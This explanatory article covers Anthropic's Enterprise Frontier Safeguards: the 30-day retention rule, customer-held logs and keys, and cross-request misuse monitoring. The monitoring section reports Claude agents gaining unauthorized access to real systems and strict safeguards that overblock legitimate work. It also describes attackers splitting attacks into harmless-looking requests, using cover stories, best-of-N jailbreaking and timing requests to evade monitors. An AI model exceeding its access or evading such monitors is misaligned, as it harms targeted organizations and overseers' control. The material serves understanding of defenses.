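# Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: customer-held logs, misuse alerts and the 30-day rule

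## Why Anthropic began keeping business customers' data

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is an arrangement Anthropic offers to businesses that use its most capable Claude AI models. The customer stores its exchanges with Claude in its own cloud account. Automated systems check them for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to build a cyberattack or the use of stolen login details, and alerts go to the customer's security team. Anthropic announced EFS on September 1, 2026 and opened it as a public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026) reported on November 23, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

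On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring that a copy of everything businesses sent to its newest models, and everything the models sent back, be kept for 30 days. This applied even to businesses whose agreements with Anthropic ruled out keeping any copy. Anthropic later softened the policy.

### Prompts, responses and zero data retention

A prompt is whatever a person or program sends to the model. It can be a typed question, but in a business it is often a draft contract, a folder of source code or a set of patient notes. The response, which Anthropic also calls an output or a completion, is what the model returns. When Claude works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps, the record of prompts and responses grows to contain a good part of the project.

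Some businesses buy Claude directly from Anthropic, through the Claude Platform (which lets a company build Claude into its own software), Claude Enterprise (a product for a company's staff) or the programming tool Claude Code. Others go through a cloud provider they already use: Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, data sent to every earlier model on Bedrock stayed inside the systems of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and the model's developer never saw it. This appealed to cautious companies, because a bank that had already vetted AWS, for example, could use Claude without vetting Anthropic too.

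Retention means keeping a copy of prompts and responses after the model has answered, whoever keeps it. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider commits to keeping no copy once the response has been sent, so it holds none that a thief could steal or a court could demand. The provider's computers still process the data, because a model has to read a prompt to answer it, and automated checks can run on the text as it passes through.

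Custody, as distinct from retention, means control over where the retained copy sits, who may read it and when it is deleted. A company can accept that somebody must keep a copy and still refuse to let an outside supplier keep it. Much of the dispute over the June policy was about custody, and EFS changes custody far more than it changes retention.

### Covered Models

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a model called Mythos Preview and described it as too dangerous for general release. Roughly 50 partners in a program called Project Glasswing could use it at first, and about 150 could by June, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). On June 9 Anthropic released a model of this class to the public for the first time, Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). It released one model under two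 names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anyone can use Fable 5, but its safeguards can block requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester. The company deliberately made the safeguards strict, accepting that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers.

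Later versions keep the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again describes a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic had by then loosened Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity.

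All these models are Covered Models, Anthropic's term for Claude models it has designated as capable enough to need extra safeguards, including data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three rounds of designations.

| Designation date | Generally available | Approved partners only |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| August 31, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
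| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

A Covered Model must be "a substantial step up from prior generations" in areas such as software engineering or cybersecurity, and must create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic attaches no test score to either condition, so customers cannot determine in advance whether the next model will qualify. They can only guess from Anthropic's statement that it will designate future models of similar capability, and from the fact that it has designated every Fable and Mythos release since June.

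Designation applies to each model separately. Customers kept their existing terms for Opus 4.8 and the other older models, so a company with zero data retention (ZDR) could continue using those models under ZDR.

### The rule of June 9

Under the June rule, Anthropic required prompts and responses for Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days and then automatically deleted, on every platform that offered the models. The company said it did this because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. According to Forrester, Anthropic also hoped its safeguards would block fewer harmless requests.

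For most users nothing changed. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans, and standard retention already applied to companies whose staff used Claude's chat product through an enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule as first published, lists the organizations that were affected: those with zero data retention (ZDR) workspaces on the Claude Platform, those using Claude Code with ZDR in Claude Enterprise, and those using Claude with ZDR through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These customers had gone to the trouble of getting ZDR, so they tended to be the ones with the most sensitive data.

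Forrester told its clients that the rule overrode the zero-data-retention (ZDR) agreements they had negotiated, for any traffic sent to the new models, and that they could not opt out. A company could limit how much of its data was retained by separating its use of the new models from its other work. On the Claude Platform, it could turn on retention for one workspace and leave ZDR in place in the others. On Microsoft Foundry, it could set up a separate subscription for the new models.

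Anthropic said that it would not train new Claude models on the data or use it for any purpose other than safety. The company added in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the September announcement of EFS, that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will."

It also restricted human access, though the wording has changed since June. At first, Anthropic wrote that employees could not open a conversation unless its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and that the reviewers' software prevented them from copying or downloading anything. The version now in force, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, rules out access by default and permits human review "only through a controlled access path", with a flag for potential harm given as an example of when that might happen.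 It omits the word "serious" and the sentence about copying. In both versions, Anthropic promises a small group of approved reviewers and a log of every access that the reviewers cannot alter. The later wording is looser, though practice may not have changed.

### The objections

Microsoft was among the first to hesitate. It limited its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms, according to a June 10 Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Reuters relied on an earlier report by The Verge. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* described the worry as staff sharing confidential information with the model. Microsoft was meanwhile offering the same model to businesses through GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry, the Free Press Journal pointed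 out.

This is less hypocritical than it may seem. A restriction during a legal review does not mean that Microsoft found the terms unacceptable, and it gave its customers much the same caution. In its notice on preview models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft warns that where a model requires retention, the model's developer "controls how data is stored and processed", and that data may be processed outside the customer's region. An administrator must turn on Fable 5 in Copilot before anyone in the organization can use it there.

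To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Amazon Bedrock, customers had to accept the "provider_data_share" setting, the only one available for these models, which sent prompts and responses to Anthropic to be kept for 30 days. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the firm Securosis, argued that this removed the reason for using Bedrock. Bedrock had been a neutral party between companies and model developers, and Farris wrote that without that neutrality it amounted to Anthropic's own service with fewer features.

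According to InfoQ, the change made Anthropic a sub-processor for regulated companies, meaning a further company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. The customer therefore had to amend contracts, update its published list of sub-processors and review its legal grounds for each use. European companies also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Hospitals and insurers needed a business associate agreement before they could share patient data, and many had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. InfoQ's evidence that companies would leave is thin, since it comes from anonymous Reddit commenters, one of whom called the change a "deal breaker" for their German employer.

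Farris also objected to how the change was introduced. The control that turned data sharing on went live the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. AWS provided a way to forbid sharing across a whole organization, but put it in a subsection of the documentation and did not announce it. Changes to the new setting also went to a different log from the one companies normally monitor for Bedrock, so a developer could turn sharing on without setting off an alarm.

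AWS and Anthropic gave customers different accounts of whether retained data stayed within AWS. AWS warned in its launch post, as InfoQ quotes it, that data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary" once a customer opted in. Anthropic wrote in its June help page that data retained through Bedrock "stays in your AWS environment". The AWS statement deserves more weight as an account of the launch, because AWS runs the boundary and had strong commercial reasons not to issue such a warning, and because the name of the setting fits it. An auditor would first ask where the data was kept, and a compliance officer who had read both statements in June could not have answered with certainty.

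Anthropic's promise not to train on the data did little to settle these concerns. The promise addresses the fear that a company's secrets might surface in a future version of Claude, but a law firm or hospital can have a duty not to give certain material to an unapproved outside party at all, however well that party behaves afterwards. For such a customer, the fact that Anthropic has a copy matters more than how long it keeps the data or why it reviews it.

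Forrester raised two further concerns. The first was that any software supplier could adopt a Mythos-class model overnight, so a company's data could reach such a model through a product it had bought for some other purpose. This is a gap in a rule that treats retention as the choice of whoever holds the Claude account. Forrester also said the 30-day window "lines up with" a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, a comparison that put safety monitoring close to government visibility. But the order as Forrester describes it covers access to models and gives the government no claim on customers' prompts.

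The first round of the dispute was short because Anthropic soon withdrew the models. On June 12, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to remove both models for all users, citing a US export control directive. The cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and not data retention. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on July 1 that the models had returned with a new automated check that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The 30-day rule was still in place.

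### The consultation

Reuters reported on August 20, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic planned to change its approach and let business customers keep the retained data on their own cloud infrastructure. Bloomberg News also reported the plan. Reuters's source said the work had been going on for months and involved more than 100 customers, including Salesforce.

Anthropic gave the same figure when it announced EFS on September 1. The customers it consulted came from finance, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications, law, retail and the public sector, and included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. It also worked with the three big cloud providers. Anthropic wrote that most of the customers understood why retention was useful for security, but that many could not easily use a model that required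 it.

The customers' reasons, as Anthropic reports them, closely match the published objections. Adding a supplier that holds sensitive data means notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Rules limit who may read privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, so anyone who reviews a flagged conversation must be on the customer's own staff. Customers also wanted assurance that Anthropic's automated monitoring would satisfy their regulators. They did not object to monitoring itself, since large companies have long watched their own networks for misuse by insiders.

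The banks were represented by the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight of its members spent months working on the design with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Scott DePasquale, ARC's president, said the eight had worked out what a systemically important bank would need: "who holds the data, who holds the keys", what automated review could see, and when, if ever, a person might look.

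Nearly everything public about the consultation comes from Anthropic or from companies that agreed to appear in its announcement. They praise the result, and Anthropic has not published the requests it turned down. Still, Anthropic's account of the complaints is believable, because Farris and others had made most of them in public within days of the launch, before there was a new product to promote. Anthropic temporarily let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR while it finished EFS.

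### From June to November 2026

- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, designates both as Covered Models and brings in the 30-day rule.
- **June 10:** Reuters reports that Microsoft is limiting its employees' use of Fable 5.
- **June 12:** Anthropic withdraws both models, citing a US export control directive.
- **July 1:** Both models are back, with the 30-day rule unchanged.
- **August 20:** Bloomberg and Reuters report that Anthropic will offer customers custody of the retained data.
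- **August 31:** Anthropic designates Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
- **September 1:** Anthropic releases the 5.1 models and announces EFS.
- **November 9:** Anthropic designates Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- **November:** EFS enters public beta, and on November 23 Bonifacic reports that customers can now keep the data themselves.

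## Where prompts and responses are stored, and who can read them

Suppose a bank's engineer pastes part of the bank's payment software into Claude Fable 5.2 and asks it to find a bug. Under the June rule, Anthropic or a cloud provider kept a copy of the code and Claude's answer for 30 days. Under EFS, the bank keeps that copy in a storage account it rents from a company such as Amazon or Google and lets an automated monitor read it.

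### The path of one prompt

The code first goes to the computers that run the model. It must be readable there because Claude cannot work on encrypted text, and real-time classifiers check it while Claude handles the request. EFS changes nothing at this stage. Prompts still leave the customer's side on every request, and only the stored copy stays with the customer. In September, Anthropic quoted the software company Cognition as saying that with EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side," which cannot be literally true of prompts.

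After Claude answers, the prompt and response go to the customer's storage. Anthropic's main technical page, *API and data retention*, calls this material "Sealed Safety Data" and explains that under EFS "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. Anthropic now has two arrangements with zero data retention (ZDR) in their names. Under "Legacy ZDR", Anthropic keeps no prompts or responses and nobody has to keep them. Under "EFS ZDR", Anthropic still keeps none, but the customer holds a full record. A bank that moves from Legacy ZDR to EFS ZDR therefore acquires a sensitive archive that it may not have had before. It must protect the archive from thieves, and a court could order the bank to produce it.

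The monitor then scans the stored record for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes automated systems that analyze conversations in the customer's cloud environment and alert the customer's security team to possible threats. Anthropic calls each alert a Safety Case.

The customer runs the storage account, so it is responsible for deleting the data. The Stack reported in September that customers would keep the data "under their own retention policies", but Anthropic still lists 30 days of retention as a requirement for every Covered Model.

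### Copies outside the customer's storage

According to Pogorelec, who was relaying Anthropic's launch article, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has reached the customer's storage. This implies that the provider holds a copy until then, but neither Pogorelec nor Anthropic's *API and data retention* states for how long. It could be seconds, if each exchange is sent as soon as Claude finishes, or hours, if the provider sends exchanges in batches. Neither source explains what happens to the provider's copy if a transfer fails, for instance because an administrator has renamed the storage folder or let a permission lapse. A cautious customer would want both answers in the contract, because while the provider holds a copy, a breach could expose it or a court could order the provider to hand it over.

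Anthropic publishes limits on how long it keeps some temporary copies. Prompt caching saves Claude from reprocessing the same long document on every request. To do this, Anthropic holds a numerical representation of the text in memory and deletes it soon after the cache expires. If a developer asks Claude to answer in a fixed format, Anthropic can keep the description of that format, but not the prompt or answer, for up to 24 hours after its last use.

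Anthropic describes a larger exception under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". Even with ZDR, it says, it may keep data where the law requires or where its automated trust and safety systems have flagged it, and it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. Those are the conversations a bank or law firm would least want a supplier to hold. The passage does not name EFS but appears to cover it, since the same page treats EFS as a form of ZDR. That seems to conflict with the statement that the provider keeps nothing after the transfer. The passage may be older wording that Anthropic has not updated for EFS, or it may describe flags raised by the real-time checks before any transfer.

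Existing ZDR agreements already include a smaller exception. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can have a record that a classifier flagged some text without keeping the text itself.

### Location, keys, permissions and logs

"Customer-held" can refer to four different kinds of control, and a company can have one without the others.

Storing the copy of prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud account settles much of the supplier problem that banks raised in the consultation, because a bank has already vetted the cloud company that stores its other records. Where the copy is stored can also determine which country's data rules apply. Under the ordinary 30-day arrangement on Amazon Bedrock, a customer that lets AWS spread requests across regions will have its data stored in whichever region processed the request, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.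 A customer that uses its own storage account can choose the region for the lasting copy, though the model may still process the prompt elsewhere.

Cloud companies encrypt stored data by default with their own keys. With customer-managed encryption keys, the customer instead creates the key in its own account with Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's key service, and can disable it there. Someone who stole the files, or an employee of the storage company who copied them, could not read them without the key.

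Access permissions determine which people and programs may open the files and use the key. The customer sets these permissions too. For example, it could let only the monitor and two members of its security team read the record, which would exclude the engineers who wrote the prompts.

Audit logs record what happened, and they prevent nothing. Three different logs matter here:

- The log of the customer's own storage account can show each time a program or person opens a file, if the customer has turned that kind of logging on.
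- The key service's log shows use of the key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* promises that every operation Anthropic performs with the key will appear there. That is less than a list of every reading, because Anthropic's software holds on to keys for short periods and can open several items after a single entry in the log.
- Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a separate feed that records each time an Anthropic employee views a customer's prompts or responses. Automated reading does not appear in it, so an empty feed is no evidence that the monitor has been idle.

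### Why the customer's key does not hide the text

Anthropic can read data encrypted under a bank's own key, but only once the bank has given it permission to use the key.

Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, the instructions for customers who hold their keys with Amazon, shows how that permission works. The customer attaches a policy to the key. The policy gives the customer's own account full control, and it lets an Anthropic identity encrypt and decrypt with the key only if each request includes the customer's organization number. That condition stops Anthropic's software from using one customer's key on another customer's data by mistake. The customer can also limit the key to particular workspaces. The key stays inside Amazon's key service, but Anthropic's software can have data decrypted whenever the policy allows it.

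These instructions cover data that Anthropic stores for customers in general. The policy for an EFS storage account may differ in detail, but the principle is the same. On AWS, a program needs permission to fetch a file encrypted in this way and permission to use the key, so the monitor must have both. If the bank refused either one, the monitor could not read the files to analyze them.

So the key protects the bank's code from thieves, other customers and storage staff who lack permission to use it, but the monitor can read everything the bank has authorized it to read. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, praised EFS for letting companies keep data in their own environments "protected with their own encryption keys" while preserving the safety checks. His description is accurate, but the checks depend on the company sharing the use of the key.

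### If the customer withdraws access

A customer that holds its own encryption key can also cut off Anthropic's access to the data. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that within about an hour of a customer disabling its key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data under it. If the customer deletes the key, Anthropic cannot recover the data. A customer cannot detach or replace a key after attaching it, and the key protects only data written after it takes effect.

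Neither that page nor *API and data retention* says what happens to a company's use of Claude if it blocks the EFS monitor. The closest published rule is that Anthropic's systems reject requests to Fable 5 with an error message if a company has not turned on retention. Anthropic could reasonably apply the same rule to a customer whose storage it can no longer read, but then an administrator's mistake with a permission might halt the company's work with Claude. If Anthropic instead allowed a grace period, misuse during that period would go unexamined. The choice matters most when an intruder has taken over a company's cloud administration, because the intruder could block the monitor before misusing Claude.

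### Whether staff can read the record

Under the ordinary 30-day arrangement, people outside the customer's company can sometimes read its conversations. On Anthropic's own platform, a small group of approved reviewers can do this. On Bedrock, the reviewers work for Amazon, and AWS says they may review traffic that a classifier has flagged.

Pogorelec reports that under EFS, only automated safety systems on the provider's side can reach prompts and responses, that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review them, and that nobody uses them to train models or classifiers. The promise about classifiers goes further than the one Anthropic made in June, which ruled out training new Claude models but not training safety classifiers.

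A customer can only partly check whether Anthropic's staff have viewed its content. Its storage log can show that Anthropic's identity opened a file at a certain time, but not whether a person was behind the access. Access Transparency adds some of the missing detail. Each entry gives the department that viewed the content and a reason chosen from a fixed list, but never the employee's name. Entries can take two business days to arrive. Anthropic is also testing a signed version of the record that can only be added to, so that customers can detect later alterations. Customers still have to trust that Anthropic's internal tools report every viewing.

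*Access Transparency* also says that in rare investigations, such as when a reviewer confirms that content is severely harmful, Anthropic preserves the content and re-encrypts it outside the customer's key, so that the customer cannot end the investigation by disabling that key. The customer receives a notice. The page describes this for data that Anthropic holds and does not specify whether it also applies to records in a customer's EFS storage. Bedrock has a separate legal exception under which AWS may store and review apparent child sexual abuse material that its systems detect in an image, and report it to the US clearinghouse for such cases.

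### Choosing only some of the parts

When Anthropic announced EFS in September, it said that customers could turn on each of its three parts separately: customer-owned storage, customer-managed encryption keys and fully automated review. The current documentation still treats "Anthropic Human Review off" as a setting distinct from EFS ZDR and describes customer-managed keys as optional.

A company that chose only the storage option would have the record in its own account, probably under the cloud company's default encryption. It would control where the record was kept and could set permissions, but it would lack the extra protection of a separate key. It would also need to confirm that human review was off. Pogorelec describes the November beta as excluding provider staff altogether, whereas the September announcement presented that exclusion as a separate choice.

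If a customer controlled the encryption key but not the storage, Anthropic would still hold the copy of its prompts and responses. Anthropic requires any Claude Platform workspace with a customer-managed key to retain data, because otherwise the key would have nothing to encrypt. The customer could cut off Anthropic's access to the record by disabling the key, which would be enough for some audits. That wouldn't help a bank whose problem is that an outside supplier has the data at all.

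With automated review alone, Anthropic would still keep the copy, but its reviewers would no longer read flagged conversations. This might suit a drug company whose main concern is who can see its safety reports. A law firm that had promised its clients never to store their documents with an unapproved company would need customer-held storage as well.

Wells Fargo wanted the fuller version. In a customer statement that Anthropic published and Help Net Security reprinted, the bank's chief information security officer, Munish Kumar Sharma, said that the bank manages both the environment where its logs are stored and the keys to them. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," he said. This sums up the split clearly, but Sharma said it on the day of the announcement, more than two months before the public beta, about a design the bank had helped to shape. Anthropic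 also operates the detection on only some platforms.

### Differences between platforms

The product names can make it hard to tell which company handles the data. Claude Platform on AWS and Amazon Bedrock are both available through Amazon, but Anthropic handles the data on the first and Amazon on the second. Google Cloud likewise offers an "Anthropic managed" version of Claude and a "Google managed" one. In each case Anthropic names one company as the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles personal data on a customer's instructions. Under EFS the same company also appears to run the monitoring. Pogorelec says that the cloud provider operates the safeguards on Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments, and that all the data stays within that provider's environment. For the remaining platforms, Anthropic's role in the table is an inference from its position as data processor.

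| Platform | Who holds the 30-day copy without EFS | Where the record sits under EFS | Who runs the monitoring | Status in the November beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic | Customer's cloud storage | Anthropic | Available |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Customer's cloud storage | Anthropic | Available |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Customer's AWS account | AWS | Available |
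| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Customer's cloud storage | Anthropic | Available |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Customer's Google Cloud account | Google | Available |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, as data processor | Azure Blob Storage (planned) | Not announced | "Coming soon" |

On Bedrock, AWS operates the checks, and a customer's record need never reach Anthropic. The phrase "Anthropic's detection" can therefore mislead, although Anthropic may well have designed the checks, since AWS says the two companies built EFS in partnership. For a hospital that has a data agreement with AWS but none with Anthropic, being able to keep its records within AWS may be the most useful feature of the arrangement.

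In June, Bedrock customers had to accept a setting that sent their data to Anthropic. When AWS introduced Fable 5.1, it required a different setting, "aws_review", which keeps prompts and responses inside AWS and does not share them with the model's developer. By early November, AWS described Fable 5 the same way. Bedrock customers could therefore keep their data from Anthropic again before EFS reached them. With EFS, they also use their own storage and keys, and Amazon's reviewers are no longer involved.

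Until December 31, 2026, AWS is also letting customers who qualify for EFS use Claude with no retained copy of their prompts and responses. It limits this to internal use, which seems to exclude companies that build Claude into products for their own customers. Anthropic said in September that it was working on support for such products.

Anthropic offers approved users several tiers of access to Claude for cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards might otherwise block. It lists EFS as a requirement for those tiers on Bedrock, but not on the other major cloud platforms.

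The beta also covers fewer services than planned. In September Anthropic said EFS would cover Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec's list of supported services in November does not include it. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that Anthropic will confirm an organization's eligibility and that filling in the form does not guarantee access. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes the intended users as zero-retention customers, the group that the June rule affected.

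### What customers give up and what they pay

EFS restricts some Claude features that depend on Anthropic storing data. *API and data retention* lists these features for Anthropic's own API, but the list may not match what happens on Bedrock or Google Cloud. Under EFS, customers cannot submit new large batches of requests for later processing, and they cannot use Claude Managed Agents, in which Anthropic hosts long-running agents for them. Both restrictions also apply to a company that has only turned human review off. On Covered Models, adding a customer-managed key also removes the option of forcing Claude's answers into a fixed data format, which many companies rely on when they feed those answers into other software.

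Some features fail outright under EFS, but others keep working and put data outside the arrangement, even if the customer has set up its storage, keys and permissions correctly. Anthropic warns customers not to count on its systems to block these features. If a developer uploads a spreadsheet through the Files API, Anthropic keeps the file until someone deletes it or it expires. If Claude runs code in one of Anthropic's containers, Anthropic can keep the container's data for up to 30 days. Versions of the web search tool since February 2026 also run code to filter their results, and a developer must turn that filtering off to stay within EFS.

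Anthropic charges nothing for EFS and says that none of its three parts changes Claude's price or the limits on how fast a customer can send requests. The customer's cloud provider charges for storing, writing and reading the files, and for moving data out of the cloud (egress). Customers presumably pay when the monitor reads the record as well as when their own staff do. Egress fees should matter less on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, where the data never leaves the provider's environment.

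Data charges for ordinary text should be small. A gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text. Moving all of it once would cost $0.09 at the egress price AWS uses in a sample question for Fable 5.1, and running that much text through one of Anthropic's most capable models would cost vastly more. Images and scanned documents take up more space, and a monitor that opens many small files can run up per-read charges. The larger expense is likely to be staff time, because the customer must maintain the storage, keys and permissions and respond to the alerts.

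## How monitoring finds misuse spread across many requests

When someone at the bank asks Claude to find a bug in the payment software, the request reads the same whether that person means to fix the bug or exploit it. EFS uses both real-time classifiers, which assess the request while Claude handles it, and cross-request monitoring, which looks for patterns across requests, sessions and accounts.

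### What each check can see

Anthropic applies real-time classifiers to all traffic, including traffic under zero data retention (ZDR), and these can stop an answer before anyone receives it.

Claude's API does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so software usually resends the whole exchange each time. A classifier that checks a single request may therefore have a long conversation to examine, but it has no access to a separate conversation that the same person opened an hour earlier, or to one under a colleague's login.

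With so little context, a classifier must either let ambiguous requests through or block a lot of honest work. Anthropic chose to block them when it released Fable 5 in June. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards "overeager" and said they focused on avoiding misses at the expense of precision. A monitor that can wait for more evidence can let a borderline request through and consider what follows.

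Cross-request monitoring examines a rolling window of traffic, dropping the oldest exchanges as new ones arrive. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across multiple requests. The monitor has to read the record to do this, so the phrase "without reading customer data" in the article's picture caption is wrong.

The monitor's weakness is that it checks requests only after Claude has answered them. Anthropic has not said how often the monitor runs or how far back it checks. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A monitor that ran once a day might not detect such an intrusion until it was over. A patient attacker could instead space the work out until the early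 requests were too old for the monitor to check. Neither check covers what people do with Claude's answers elsewhere or what they ask another company's model.

### What the monitor looks for

Anthropic lists among the monitor's targets efforts to build cyber or biological attack capabilities, and evidence that an unauthorized person has a customer's credentials. Pogorelec adds AI agents that act beyond their users' intentions. Anthropic's list begins with "including", so the monitor may look for other things too. The September threat report also covers fraud and political influence campaigns, but Anthropic has not named either as an EFS target.

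In cyber and biological misuse, the suspect is usually the user. But a drug company's scientists and a bank's security testers ask alarming questions as part of their jobs, and a single question rarely gives a monitor enough information to tell whether the project is suspicious or only the subject is.

When someone misuses Claude with stolen credentials, the customer is the victim. An API key is a secret code that lets software use Claude and charges the owner for it. A thief can sell the key or run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity appears under the owner's account in Anthropic's records. According to Anthropic, one criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Detecting stolen credentials is probably the part of EFS that customers want most for their own sake,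 since it might reveal a break-in they had missed.

An agent may overstep without anyone having bad intent. Pogorelec's example is an agent that exploits software flaws to get into an internal database without permission. Anthropic reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. It has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most of its own internal use of its most advanced agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A single session may be enough to reveal an overstep, so finding this target depends less on linking separate sessions than finding the others does.

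### The argument for stored data

Anthropic's case for keeping data has three steps:

1. Attackers can split serious misuse into requests that each look harmless.
2. Recognizing the misuse requires linking those requests.
3. Linking them requires stored data.

In an August risk report, Anthropic called its 30-day rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic probably believes the rule is essential, since it was losing customers' goodwill over it.

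OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, accepts much of this argument. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agreed that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, and that its existing checks compatible with zero data retention (ZDR) judge each interaction alone. The admission carries some weight because OpenAI was promoting ZDR at the time and had a commercial reason to downplay the problem. The two companies disagree about whether the solution requires anyone to retain customers' prompts and responses.

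### Splitting an attack into harmless pieces

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides the best public evidence of misuse split across many requests. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations, a small number of which the group broke into. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators divided the work into small tasks, withheld the purpose from Claude and claimed to be a security firm doing defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

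The September 2026 report describes a similar operation against roughly fifty organizations. Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, had one AI agent divide work among many others. They saved their targets, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions, so each session could resume where an earlier one had stopped. Anyone who read only a single session would have seen just a fragment of the operation.

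Some of the split tasks in the 2025 case were still suspicious on their own. Claude wrote code to exploit security flaws and collected passwords, and a careful check could have questioned those tasks at the time. The cover story seems to have mattered as much as splitting the work. So the evidence supports the weaker claim that splitting makes the warning signs harder to notice.

In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A classifier might block nearly all of them but miss the one that works, while a monitor with access to the whole series would easily detect the near-copies.

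Both reports come from Anthropic, which is also the one making the argument, and it says it picked the September cases because they were notable, not typical. Those cases also involved older models. Apart from one case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models to include. Strict safeguards may explain that, or the models may have been too new, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. Because Anthropic has reported little harm from Covered Models so far, the case for monitoring them more closely rests on what more capable models could do.

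The fifty organizations in the September case were targets of the attack. Monitoring their own use of Claude through EFS would not have helped them, because the operators worked from other accounts. EFS could detect a similar group only if it used an EFS customer's account, for example with a stolen key.

### How weak evidence adds up

An invented example shows why linking can help so much. Suppose that someone is misusing 1 account in 10,000, and that an account sends a series of requests, each 1.5 times likelier under misuse than under normal work. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.5 for each request. The odds begin at 1 to 9,999, so after *n* requests they are:

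odds of misuse = (1 / 9,999) × 1.5ⁿ

| Requests linked | Odds multiplied by | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | about 58 | 0.6% |
| 20 | about 3,300 | 25% |
| 30 | about 192,000 | 95% |

A classifier that scored these requests one at a time would rate each as almost certainly harmless, while a monitor that linked twenty of them would put the chance of misuse at one in four. That is high enough to justify a closer look, but an alert at that point would be wrong three times out of four.

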